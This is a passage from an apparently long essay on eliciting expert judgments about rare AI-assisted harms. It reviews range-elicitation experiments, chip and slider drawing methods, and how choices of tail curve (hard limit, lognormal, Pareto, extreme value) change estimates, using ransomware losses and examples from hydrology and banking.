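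Ranges for a major new threat contained the true value less often. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* tested 93 experts and 1,459 other people on four quantities. Their 75% ranges should have contained three of the four true values on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.82 and the other people's 0.49. All four quantities concerned the same pandemic, so somebody who misjudged how it would develop could easily miss several at once. Similarly, an expert who misjudges how criminals will use AI could miss many of 50 estimates at once.

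Knowing the field doesn't reliably stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one topic. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so experts missed about as often as novices. Someone choosing a panel could easily take those narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge.

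Narrow ranges may not always show that people are too sure of themselves. O'Hagan points out that researchers may pick surprising facts for quiz questions, which would make reasonable ranges look too narrow. This doesn't explain the results for disease rates and COVID-19, which were forecasts. The LessWrong post suggests that people state narrower ranges than they would accept at 90%. If so, better questions should recover some of the missing width. The results of asking for each end separately fit this view, and so does *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, which describes a computer program that never asks for a range. People repeatedly judge whether the quantity is more or less than some value, and the program infers a range from their answers. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight direct methods.

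### Asking for the range before the best guess

In both SHELF and the four-step question, experts give the two ends of their range first. People who start with a best guess may anchor on it and set the ends too close to it. Starting with the ends should also make experts think about evidence for high and low values before they settle on a best guess.

The evidence for this order is weaker than the reasoning. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found instead that people who first wrote down a best estimate gave better calibrated ranges. In one of Soll and Klayman's experiments, giving the median before, between or after the ends made no difference. Three later online experiments compared the two orders, using a version of the four-step question with a total of about 550 American and Canadian adults. The order changed neither the width of the ranges nor people's confidence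 in them. Rescaled to 80%, the ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time, close to the specialists' 68%. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last.

These participants answered questions such as what percentage of people had petted a cat in the past three days, so all the answers lay between 0% and 100%. An anchor might matter more for a loss that could be $100 million or $10 billion. Asking for the range first takes no extra work if the researcher needs it anyway, but there is little reason to expect it to fix overconfidence.

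SHELF adds a check that could be more useful. The facilitator asks the expert to imagine that someone has measured the true value and found it just outside the range. The expert keeps the range if they think the measurement must be wrong, and widens it if they can see how the measurement might be right.

### Harms that span several powers of ten

A linear scale is almost useless to an expert who thinks an AI-assisted epidemic could kill anywhere from 100 to 10 million people. On a 10-centimetre line, every outcome below 100,000 deaths would fall within the first millimetre. The midpoint would be about 5 million deaths, although the expert might consider 1,000 just as likely as a million. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same space, and the midpoint is about 32,000. In conversation, the researcher can get the same effect by asking whether the toll could be ten times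 higher, rather than a million deaths higher.

Ranges should also be widened by multiplying instead of adding. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses the example of the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yards. The first range was 20,000 to 100,000, which already contained the answer of 89,214. Making it one and a half times as wide on a logarithmic scale gave 13,000 to 150,000, while the same widening on an ordinary scale would have given 0 to 120,000. For a loss between $100 million and $10 billion, the logarithmic version gives $32 million to $32 billion, while the ordinary one puts the lower end at minus $2.4 billion. The factor of one and a half is a guess about how overconfident people are, and nobody knows the right factor for AI losses.

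### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Raising the yearly chance of an event from 0.1% to 1% multiplies its expected harm by ten, but experience hardly helps anyone tell the two chances apart. Over a 40-year career, an expert would have a 67% chance of never seeing the event if its yearly chance were 1%, and a 96% chance if it were 0.1%. Most experts would therefore have no such event to remember in either case.

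People also seem to treat different high levels of confidence as the same. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport on a Friday evening, a journey that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. They seem to have looked for a time that was very likely to be enough, whatever the exact wording. This was a single small sample and didn't test 99% against 99.9%, but there is no obvious reason why those would be easier to tell apart. The ransomware expert's 95th percentile is $2.1 billion and the 99th is $3.9 billion, so answering $2.1 billion to both questions would cut the 99th percentile almost in half.

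The response scale can make this worse. In the large Delphi study, anyone who used only whole percentage points could not give an answer between 0% and 1%. A scale with steps at one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 would at least let them distinguish between small probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose approach Murray and colleagues describe, use bands that each cover a factor of ten. Such bands reduce false precision, but an expert who can't tell 1% from 0.1% can still pick the wrong band.

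Probabilities may be easier to picture when stated as frequencies, such as one year in 1,000. Hemming and colleagues cite studies in which many common biases disappeared when researchers changed how they framed questions and presented information. However, this doesn't show that experts can distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000. AI also won't stay the same for 1,000 years, so the question makes more sense if the expert imagines 1,000 versions of next year and estimates how many contain the catastrophe.

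Researchers can ask an expert to compare the AI harm with a more familiar event, such as one that happens about once a century, and say which is more likely and by how many times. Han-Hui Por and David Budescu (2017) found that probabilities were more accurate when people judged such ratios than when they estimated each probability directly. The familiar event has to be well chosen, and there may be no good one for attacks that depend on new AI capabilities.

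Experts can be good at noticing wrong numbers when some record of past events exists. While checking their baselines, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons for each, and secretly falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was one expert judging steps in attacks that criminals already carry out, so it is little evidence that experts would notice wrong probabilities near 0.1% for attacks that have never happened.

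An expert can also estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. For example, three steps that each have a 10% chance if the earlier steps happen give a 0.1% chance overall. Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) found that such conditional judgments improved accuracy. However, errors in the steps multiply, as they do in the ransomware model.

Imagining how an extreme loss came about should keep experts from thinking only about the most likely outcome. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) had people make an estimate, imagine that it was wrong, consider why and then estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than when people just guessed twice. But the study tested best guesses, and vivid stories may lead experts to give an extreme too high a probability. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people estimated why a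 car might fail to start. When several specific causes were left off the list and covered only by "all other problems", people gave more probability to the causes that remained. A panel that lists five routes to a $10 billion loss will probably give it a higher chance than a panel that considers only the total. The higher figure may be better if the routes are real and the experts had forgotten them, but the list alone could also have raised it.

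## What changes when experts draw the distribution?

Experts can show on a screen how likely they think each size of loss is, instead of stating percentiles. The researcher can then read any percentile from the whole distribution. But in most of these methods the researcher first divides the possible losses into ranges, and the choice of ranges affects the answer.

### Chips, sliders and curves

In the roulette method, the expert sees a row of bins, each covering a range of values, and stacks chips in them. Someone who puts one chip in the first bin and three in the second is judging the second range three times as likely. SHELF typically uses about ten bins to cover the range the expert has already called plausible. Experts find this easy, according to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, but SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles (two values that split the possibilities into three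 equally likely parts) instead. One reason is that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever bins they are shown. The other is that they are tempted to build a nice shape without thinking hard about the probabilities.

With sliders, the expert drags a bar for each bin to set its percentage. This is the on-screen version of the interval probabilities that Haran tested.

Other tools let the expert shape a curve. In *Eliciting Uncertain Resilience Information for Risk Mitigation*, Egan, Menkov and Kantor describe one that specialists in computer supply chains used to estimate how much a countermeasure would reduce a risk. The expert moves three dots to set the median and the two ends of the range, and can raise two more dots to make the extremes more likely. After a training video of three or four minutes, experts could assess 7 to 12 countermeasures in 15 to 20 minutes. At that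 pace, the 50 estimates in the ransomware study would take 1 to 2.5 hours per round.

An expert can also draw exceedance probabilities as a curve, which starts near 100% on the left and can only fall. The ransomware expert from the earlier examples would draw it through 50% at $500 million, 6% at $2 billion and 1% at $3.9 billion. A logarithmic vertical axis makes rare losses easy to show. However, exceedance curves are less familiar. Ibrekk and Morgan found in 1987 that untrained people preferred histograms to eight other displays, including cumulative curves, as Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) note in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*.

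The SHELF developers provide free software for several of these methods. The current version fits standard curves to an expert's answers and reports the probabilities and percentiles those curves imply (Oakley, 2026, *SHELF*). MATCH, a free web tool built on an earlier version of the same code, offers five ways of answering and lets people log in from different places (Morris, Oakley and Crowe, 2014, *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*).

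### What 20 chips cannot show

An expert with 20 chips can only assign probability in steps of 5%. The ransomware expert sees a 0.9% chance of a loss above $4 billion, so the closest available answers are 0% and 5%. Losses of that size average about $5.6 billion in the expert's distribution and add about $50 million to the expected loss. Leaving the bins above $4 billion empty removes that $50 million, while putting one chip there could increase the amount added to $280 million.

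SHELF doesn't fix the number of chips, since only their proportions matter, but its software has a similar limit. The default grid has ten bins with room for ten chips each, according to Oakley's documentation. A bin with one chip is therefore at least a tenth as likely as the fullest bin. If the expert gives the fullest bin 28%, the smallest nonzero probability they can give another bin is 2.8%.

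With more chips, an expert can show smaller probabilities. 100 chips are enough to show 1%, but 0.1% would take 1,000, and few people would place that many carefully.

A second grid for the tail alone needs far fewer chips. Suppose the expert first gives a 6% chance of a loss above $2 billion. The researcher then asks the expert to assume the loss has passed $2 billion and to place 20 new chips over the larger amounts. Each chip is now worth 5% of 6%, or 0.3%. The expert puts 17 chips between $2 billion and $4 billion and 3 between $4 billion and $8 billion. The chance of a loss above $4 billion is therefore 0.9%, which matches the expert's belief. A third grid could cover losses above $8 billion.

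The second grid has its own weaknesses. If the expert should have said 3% instead of 6%, every probability in the tail will be twice as high as it should be. The expert may also spread chips too evenly over the new bins.

### The same beliefs on two grids

The table shows how the ransomware expert might place 20 chips on two grids. One has ten equal bins of $500 million, from zero to $5 billion. The other has ten bins from $31 million to $32 billion, each twice as wide as the one before, so they look equally wide on a logarithmic axis.

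| Equal bins | Chips | Doubling bins | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0–500 million | 10 | $63–125 million | 1 |
| $500 million–1 billion | 6 | $125–250 million | 3 |
| $1–1.5 billion | 2 | $250–500 million | 6 |
| $1.5–2 billion | 1 | $500 million–1 billion | 6 |
| $2–2.5 billion | 1 | $1–2 billion | 3 |
| All others | 0 | $2–4 billion | 1 |

With equal bins, half the chips go into the lowest bin, so the expert cannot show whether a loss of $50 million is more or less likely than one of $450 million. The expert has only one chip left for all losses above $2 billion. No single bin in that range warrants even half a chip, so the expert would naturally put it in the bin that starts at $2 billion. The finished drawing then gives no probability to losses above $2.5 billion, although the expert thinks there is a 3% chance of one. The doubling bins extend the drawing to $4 billion.

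The peak also moves, from the far left on the equal bins to a bin centred on $500 million on the doubling bins. Both peaks are correct, because the doubling bins get wider as the losses grow and so collect more probability. But an expert who starts by putting most of the chips on "the most likely loss", about $230 million here, will put the peak too low on the doubling grid.

An expert who draws a symmetrical shape because it looks tidy will leave little room for extreme losses on an ordinary axis but will automatically include them on a logarithmic one. For example, chips in a row of 1, 3, 6, 6, 3, 1 look like a bell. On the doubling bins, the last chip covers losses of four to eight times the median. On the first six equal bins, the median would be $1.5 billion and the last chip would cover losses of at most twice that.

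A misplaced chip distorts the expected loss most when it is in the highest bin. On the doubling grid, that bin runs from $16 billion to $32 billion, and one chip at its midpoint adds $1.2 billion to the expected loss, more than the expert's entire expected loss of about $740 million. On the equal grid, a chip in the highest bin would add about $240 million. The researcher can keep the doubling grid but should question any chip at the far right. Having the expert fill in both grids would also help, since a large difference in the chance of exceeding, say, $2 billion would show that the layout is affecting the answer.

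The same problem could affect the large Delphi study, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. An even spread would put 20 points on the catastrophic level. Suppose the experts' answers gave three quarters of the weight to what they believed and one quarter to an even spread. Someone who thought a catastrophe had no chance would then give it 5%. The average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, even with measures to reduce it. This doesn't prove that the layout produced the numbers, but a second version with more levels at the lower end could test whether it did.

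### Experiments on drawn and stated answers

The main experimental evidence for drawing comes from Goldstein and Rothschild, who recruited 619 adults through an online labour market. Each participant saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10 in a minute, then predicted another 100 draws from the same source. One group drew its predictions by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one for each number. Another group imagined the new draws sorted from smallest to largest and stated the values at seven positions, such as the 50th and the 90th.

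People who placed balls were off by 0.94 on average, compared with 2.09 for people who stated values. The 80% ranges drawn with balls contained about 82% of the numbers, which is close to perfect calibration. When people stated the ends of an 80% range, it contained between 48% and 65% of the numbers, depending on how the researchers asked and whether they removed confused answers. Drawing also made people less sensitive to the order in which the numbers appeared. Changing it moved the drawn percentiles by 0.4 on average and the stated ones by 1.2.

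Drawing may do better partly because it prevents confusion. About 60% of those who stated seven values gave some in an impossible order, for instance a 75th ball smaller than the 50th. People who place balls in columns can't make that mistake. When Goldstein and Rothschild dropped the impossible answers, individuals' errors were only 26% larger with the stated method than with drawing, and the averages across people were equally accurate. Specialists working with a facilitator would probably not make such mistakes often, so drawing may help them less.

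Drawing had its largest advantage at the extreme. For the highest of the 100 balls, the stated answers were about four times as far off as the drawn ones. The experiment shows that people can report a distribution they have just watched, but this may not carry over to rare AI harms. Nobody in the experiment had to imagine a value they hadn't seen, and no ball could be higher than 10. Experts estimating the harm from AI-assisted ransomware haven't watched 100 years of it, so they would have to imagine the extreme values.

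In *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner compared seven graphical interfaces with the traditional questions. Even the most complicated interfaces took laypeople less time and gave more accurate results than the questions did.

The type of drawing also matters. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) reports ten studies with 14,553 people, in which stacking markers in bins was usually more accurate than moving sliders. People using sliders were more likely to start with the lowest bins, and they put too much probability there. In most of the earlier studies in *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (Hu and Simmons, 2020), people had to reproduce numbers they had just seen, such as the fuel economy of 50 cars.

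The exception was distributions skewed to the right, where most values are low and a few are very high; results for these were mixed. Losses usually have this shape, so the case for chips is weakest where risk analysts would most want to rely on it. The results were probably mixed because overfilling the low bins does less harm when most of the probability belongs there anyway, though it could still take probability away from the tail. Starting with the highest bin might prevent this, but people might then overfill that bin.

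Drawing a distribution doesn't seem to make people less sure of themselves, even when it produces wider ranges. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2023, *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*) had people predict football results or other people's preferences. They randomly assigned some participants to fill in a distribution, then measured everyone's confidence in the same way. The researchers expected the distribution to lower people's confidence in their first guess, but it usually raised it and sometimes had no effect. In three of the studies, they also tried to lower people's confidence, and these attempts either failed or backfired.

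This is another reason to doubt Haran's finding that assigning probabilities to intervals led to wider and better calibrated ranges. People may feel they should put some probability in every bin, even those they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons also found that the width of people's 90% ranges was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their predictions. Wider ranges can still be useful, because they contain the truth more often. But if an expert puts 1% on a loss above $10 billion only to avoid leaving a bin empty, that 1% isn't based on anything the expert knows about ransomware.

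None of these experiments tested specialists on questions in their own field or examined a tail that extended beyond what people had seen or could easily imagine. Egan and colleagues worked with specialists, but they had only informal reports that the tool was easy to use and did not test its accuracy. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* explains that such tests are rare because they require many experts, randomly assigned to different methods, and many questions whose answers eventually become known.

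### Showing experts what their drawing implies

Once the expert has finished, the software can fit a smooth curve and turn it into statements such as "you give 1 chance in 200 to losses above $10 billion". The expert can accept the statement or change the answers that led to it. In MATCH, the curve changes as the expert adjusts the median or quartiles, a feature O'Hagan recommends in *SHELF*.

Some errors in a fitted curve are easy to correct because the curve contradicts an answer the expert has already given. In an example from *Getting Started with SHELF*, the expert's lower quartile is 25, so the probability of a value below 25 should be 25%, but one fitted curve gives 28.3%. The same curve has a 5th percentile of 15.2, which was not among the expert's original answers. An expert who finds 15.2 absurd now knows that either the curve or one of those answers is wrong.

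A workshop that O'Hagan ran on long-term illness among people over 85 shows both the value of feedback and its limits. The first curve he fitted was symmetrical and missed the skew in the five experts' group judgments, so it was discarded. Its replacement ruled out a fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. O'Hagan pointed out this limit, which was probably unrealistic, but the experts decided that such a fall was unlikely enough to ignore. They may have been right, but for a harm whose expected loss comes mostly from extreme outcomes, the same decision could remove most of what the panel was supposed to estimate.

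Large errors can also be much harder to see in a curve than in numbers. In Egan and colleagues' tool, the expert sets the dots and a formula sets the shape between them. Suppose we stretch the tool's scale to run from zero to $5 billion, and the ransomware expert puts the lower end at zero, the median at $500 million and the upper end at $5 billion. The curve then gives a 0.03% chance of a loss above $2 billion, although the expert believes it is 6%. The expert can raise the dot at the upper end until the chance is 6%, but the chance of a loss above $4 billion will then be about 2%, twice what the expert believes.

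Feedback is least reliable for the rarest losses, because the expert has little to compare it with. The ransomware expert's median was $500 million, with quartiles of $275 million and $910 million. SHELF's software could fit these with a lognormal curve or with a log Student-t curve, which has a heavier tail. The chance of a loss above $10 billion is about 1 in 3,000 under the lognormal and about 1 in 65 under the log Student-t. An expert who struggles to tell 1% from 0.1% might accept whichever number the software shows and then defend it as their own. None of the experiments above measured whether feedback makes tails more accurate.

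A researcher can reduce this risk by asking for the chance of a loss above $10 billion before showing any curve. If the expert answers 1 in 500, neither curve fits, so the researcher has a reason to look for another. The researcher could also show both curves, in random order, and ask the expert which is closer and why. An expert who rejects 1 in 65 because no more than a few thousand firms could be attacked in a year is using knowledge of ransomware. If the expert accepts both, the median and quartiles are the expert's judgment, but the tail comes from the software.

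## What fixes the tail beyond the last quantile an expert gives?

Suppose an expert thinks the loss from a serious AI-assisted cyberattack has a 5th percentile of $1 million, a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million. These answers imply only that each of the worst 5% of attacks costs more than $100 million. The analyst who fits a curve to them has to supply the shape of the tail beyond that point. Several standard curves match all three answers exactly, but their 99.9th percentiles can differ by a factor of more than thirty.

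### Three tails from the same answers

The simplest curve has a hard upper limit. Some methods of combining experts extend the stated range by 10% at each end and rule out anything beyond it. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the expert's range runs from 6 to 8, so 10% of it is 0.2:

limit = 10^(8 + 0.2) = $158 million

The analyst spreads the last 5% of the probability evenly over those 0.2 units. The 99.9th percentile is then 98% of the way to the limit, because 4.9 of the 5 percentage points lie below it:

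99.9th percentile = 10^(8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = $157 million

A lognormal curve has no limit. It assumes that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, where the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median and the 99.9th is 3.090. The expert's median and 95th percentile are one unit apart, so the standard deviation is 1/1.645, or 0.608:

99.9th percentile = 10^(7 + 3.090 × 0.608) = $756 million

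mean = 10^7 × exp[(0.608 × ln 10)² / 2] = $27 million

An analyst who expects a heavy tail can instead attach a Pareto tail at the 95th percentile. The probability then falls as a power of the loss, at a speed set by the exponent *a*:

P(loss > x) = 5% × ($100 million / x)^a

With an exponent of 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. The probability of a loss above *x* falls to 0.1% when *x* is 50 times $100 million, so the 99.9th percentile is $5 billion.

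| | Hard limit | Lognormal | Pareto tail, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | $145 million | $260 million | $500 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $157 million | $756 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Mean | $26 million | $27 million | Infinite |

The third row could matter to a regulator. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The same expert's answers are consistent with either no chance of such a loss or a 1 in 200 chance.

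The first two means are almost equal, but only because the curve with the limit puts more probability on losses just below $100 million. The Pareto mean depends heavily on the exponent, a, and the expert's three answers contain no information about it. When a is above 1, the tail adds 5% × $100 million × a/(a − 1) to the mean, which is $10 million for an exponent of 2, $15 million for 1.5 and $55 million for 1.1. When a is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

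These are just three of the possible curves. Colman's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, describes a method that can generate any number of curves that match an expert's quantiles. Colman argues that a full account of the uncertainty has to consider this whole range, because choosing a textbook curve adds information that nobody has justified.

The tail also depends on whether the 95th percentile is right. If this expert were as overconfident as people typically are with 90% ranges, $100 million would be about the 75th percentile. The 99.9th percentile would then rise from $5 billion to $25 billion with the Pareto tail, and from $756 million to about $380 billion with the lognormal. The lognormal estimate rises more because its tail depends on the width of the whole range, while the Pareto exponent stays at 1.

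### The upper limit in the ransomware study

Murray and colleagues used curves with a hard upper limit for the ransomware panel's quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack. These were PERT curves, which have a minimum *a*, a maximum *b* and a peak at *m*, the expert's best guess. The mean follows from those three numbers:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A program chose *a* and *b* to bring the curve as close as possible to the ends of each expert's range. The researchers didn't ask the experts for *b*, so the maximum is a by-product of the fit, even though it rules out every larger loss.

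Suppose an expert gives a best guess of $10 million and is 90% confident that the answer lies between $1 million and $100 million. The closest PERT curve has a minimum near zero and a maximum of about $200 million. Its 99.9th percentile is $157 million, the same as with the simple 10% rule. Under this curve, the chance of a value above $180 million is less than 1 in 30,000, compared with about 1 in 50 under the lognormal.

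The PERT curve also fits the lower end badly, with a 5th percentile of $3.8 million instead of $1 million. Its mean is $40 million, compared with $27 million for the lognormal, because $10 million is its most likely value rather than its median and it puts a lot of probability on losses of tens of millions. So a hard limit can remove the extreme losses and still raise the average.

The simulation multiplies each expert's factors to get a total, so that total can't exceed the product of the factors' maximums. If the fitted maximums were 500 gangs, 100 attempts per gang and $2 million per successful attack, no simulated total could exceed $100 billion. No single factor had a heavy-tailed curve, so the heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability must have come from wider ranges, from multiplying the factors and from mixing nine experts' distributions.

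Murray and colleagues chose this family of curves because it can be strongly skewed and can't produce impossible values. They mention lognormal curves as an option for costs, but left them out to keep the first version simple. For the same reason, they left out a two-level simulation, in which an outer loop would vary what the experts are unsure of and an inner loop would vary the outcomes.

The method paper acknowledges that the three-point estimates capture only uncertainty about the mean, so the method probably underestimates the total risk when a factor such as damage per attack has a heavy tail. This is why the researchers advise modeling extreme losses separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount to an expected loss.

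An upper limit is easier to defend for an average than for a single attack, because an average is lower than the worst attack that goes into it. But a heavy tail makes the average uncertain too. An expert who can't tell whether the tail exponent is 1.1 or 2 doesn't know whether attacks above $100 million add $55 million or $10 million to the average.

### Asking about the 1-in-1,000 loss

To model the tail separately, the researcher can ask the expert for the losses that 1 attack in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would exceed. If the expert answers $60 million, $600 million and $6 billion, each step is a factor of ten, which implies a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. The lognormal curve would give $60 million, $260 million and $756 million, with ratios of 4.3 and 2.9. Shrinking ratios indicate a tail lighter than any Pareto tail.

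The researcher can also ask for the ratio directly, for example how many times worse the 1-in-1,000 attack is than the 1-in-100 attack. For a Pareto tail:

exponent = 1 / log10(ratio)

If the worst attack in a thousand does ten times as much damage as the worst in a hundred, the tail exponent is 1. A ratio of 3 gives 2.1, and a ratio of 2 gives 3.3. An expert who finds it hard to put a dollar figure on the worst attack in a thousand may still have reasons to think the ratio is 3 rather than 10.

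Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with very large observations, offers a more general curve. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, with a shape parameter written ξ. When ξ is negative, the losses have a ceiling. When it is zero, the tail is exponential, and when it is positive, the tail is heavy, with an exponent of 1/ξ. The three answers determine ξ:

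(1-in-1,000 loss − 1-in-100 loss) / (1-in-100 loss − 1-in-10 loss) = 10^ξ

For the expert who answered $60 million, $600 million and $6 billion, the steps are $540 million and $5.4 billion, so ξ is 1. If the answers were $60 million, $160 million and $260 million, the steps would be equal and ξ would be zero.

The theory still requires judgment. Its basic version assumes a long series of independent events from a distribution that stays the same. Colman says these conditions have rarely if ever been met in practice. AI-assisted attacks would probably violate them quickly as models and defences change.

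### Extreme rainfall and waves

Hydrologists have for decades asked experts about floods rarer than any on record, because engineers need to know about them. Coles and Tawn (1996), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data*, combined an expert's judgments with a daily rainfall series. They asked about the 10-year rainfall, meaning the amount with a 10% chance of being exceeded in a year, and about the increases from the 10-year to the 100-year level and from the 100-year to the 1,000-year level. Because these increases can't be negative, the expert's answers can't put a rarer level below a more common one.

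According to Colman, the expert gave twelve judgments, but only six went directly into the analysis. These were a median and a 90th percentile for each of the three quantities. Extra answers can still be useful as a check. In a worked example on rainfall, Colman compared the levels implied by the fitted model with further quantiles that had not been used to fit it. Gaioni et al. (2010) similarly turned stated quantiles into the parameters of an extreme-value curve for the Sabine River in the southern United States, and examined how sensitive the results were to those inputs.

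Rainfall experts have two advantages over anyone who estimates AI harms. They know how rain behaves at many other sites, and they can correct their estimates using the local record. A Bayesian analysis starts with the expert's judgment and adjusts it using data. With no data on AI-assisted catastrophes, the analysis would leave that judgment unchanged.

Even a long record can leave the tail almost undetermined. Colman and the hydrodynamicist Rod Rainey studied waves west of Shetland, where designers of oil rigs need to know the height of a wave expected once in 10,000 years. They had about 350,000 measurements from 45 years, but their first model used only the highest value from each year, which left 45 data points, and assumed almost nothing about the shape of the tail. Its 95% range for the 1,000-year significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of waves, extended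 beyond 40 metres. The highest value ever recorded by instruments was about 18.5 metres.

Colman and Rainey then used knowledge about the shape of the tail to rule out positive values of ξ. This eliminated the implausible heights, which 45 years of data had not been enough to exclude. Colman later questioned Rainey formally about waves at another site. Rainey put the 10-year level between 13 and 19 metres and the steps up to rarer levels between 1 and 3 metres. An expert on cybercrime would find it much harder to justify such small steps, because no law of physics prevents one attack from costing a hundred times more than another.

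### Choosing a ceiling

For some harms, an expert can defend a maximum. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, and a gang can't collect a larger ransom than its victim can raise. But the victim's ability to pay doesn't limit the cost to its customers and suppliers, so the maximum ransom could be far less than the total harm.

Experts can also set a physical ceiling too low. British engineers used an estimate of "probable maximum precipitation" to design reservoirs. NS Energy describes a 2000 study by the consulting engineers Babtie, which found that a newer handbook's estimates of the 10,000-year rainfall were on average 14% higher than this maximum. Either the maximum was too low or the newer method's tail was too heavy.

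A ceiling doesn't always have to be precise. Suppose we keep the Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, but count every loss above the ceiling as equal to it. Raising the ceiling from $10 billion to $1 trillion then increases the tail's contribution to the mean from $28 million to $51 million, which is less than double. With a heavier tail, at an exponent of 0.5, the same change increases it from $95 million to almost $1 billion. The researcher therefore needs to know roughly how heavy the tail is before deciding how much effort to put into the ceiling.

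### What banks learned from worst-case scenarios

Banks have asked their own staff about extreme losses from fraud, system failures and other operational problems. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, made this compulsory for banks that used its Advanced Measurement Approach to calculate their required capital. *Scenario Analysis*, a textbook chapter on operational risk, explains that the exercise focuses on rare, catastrophic events.

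The rule, quoted in a handbook chapter also called *Scenario Analysis*, required banks to get "reasoned assessments of plausible severe losses" from experienced managers and risk experts. Banks could express these assessments as parameters of a loss distribution. They also had to consider several losses happening at once and compare the assessments with actual losses over time.

A common set of questions covered the average number of losses in a year, the most likely loss and the worst-case loss. "Worst case" is a risky phrase unless the question attaches a probability to it. A manager with 20 years' experience of ten losses a year has seen about 200 losses, so the worst one they remember is roughly a 1-in-200 loss. At the same rate, a once-in-1,000-years loss is a 1-in-10,000 loss. In the earlier example, that loss would be $1.8 billion under the lognormal and $50 billion with the Pareto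 tail.

Banks also had to explain the size of the loss. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a discussion published by Risk.net, Nedim Baruh says that banks used to sit in a room with experts and rely mainly on their opinions about severity. The teams that checked the banks' models then began to ask for evidence. If somebody said that a scenario could cost $1 billion, they asked what would drive the loss that high. The discussion describes a more structured approach that starts with the resource at risk, then considers the probability of an event and the cost if it happens.

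An AI panel could use this directly. An expert who gives $5 billion for the 1-in-1,000 attack could say how many firms it would hit, how long they would be out of action and what each day would cost.

The banks' experience doesn't show that their extreme estimates were accurate. The Actuary's *Calculated Risk* reports a widespread view that operational risk management relies too much on expert judgment and too little on evidence from losses. Comparing estimates with actual losses, as the rule requires, can expose mistakes about common events within a few years, but checking an estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss would take centuries.

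### Are these numbers invented?

One objection to asking experts what the worst AI-assisted attack in a thousand would cost is that nobody knows, so they would have to invent a number. This objection is largely right. Experts struggle to tell 1% from 0.1%, as described earlier, and when asked for a 1-in-1,000 loss, they may give the largest loss that comes to mind. People could then trust that number too much because it came from an expert.

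But if analysts refuse to ask experts about the tail, their choice of curve still sets it. A PERT curve fitted to the $1 million to $100 million range gives a loss of $300 million zero probability, while a lognormal gives it a chance of about 1 in 130. The expert might reject both figures if asked. A direct question at least produces an answer with reasons that others can challenge, while the choice of curve may appear only in a technical appendix.

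*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that, for AI risk in general, decision-makers can't avoid using rough probabilities from experts when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It compares the AI debate with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to draw on. This argument justifies asking experts for such probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate.

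Often the best response is to calculate the result with several tails and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a safeguard would halve the expected loss in the earlier example. It would save about $13 million with either the hard limit or the lognormal tail, and about $33 million with a Pareto tail capped at $1 trillion and a lognormal curve below the 95th percentile. If the safeguard costs $5 million, it is worthwhile with all three tails, so the panel doesn't need to agree on one. If it costs $20 million, it is worthwhile only with the Pareto tail, so the panel should spend its time estimating the 1-in-1,000 loss.

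Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement at their workshop that the field will need several models, because differences between their results show which assumptions matter most. Participants also raised the concern that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such an estimate can still help compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a risk below a legal threshold. A hard upper limit on each factor makes this problem worse.

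### When the model is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen

Very small probabilities have a further weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. But the theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made an arithmetic mistake. The full probability is:

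P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

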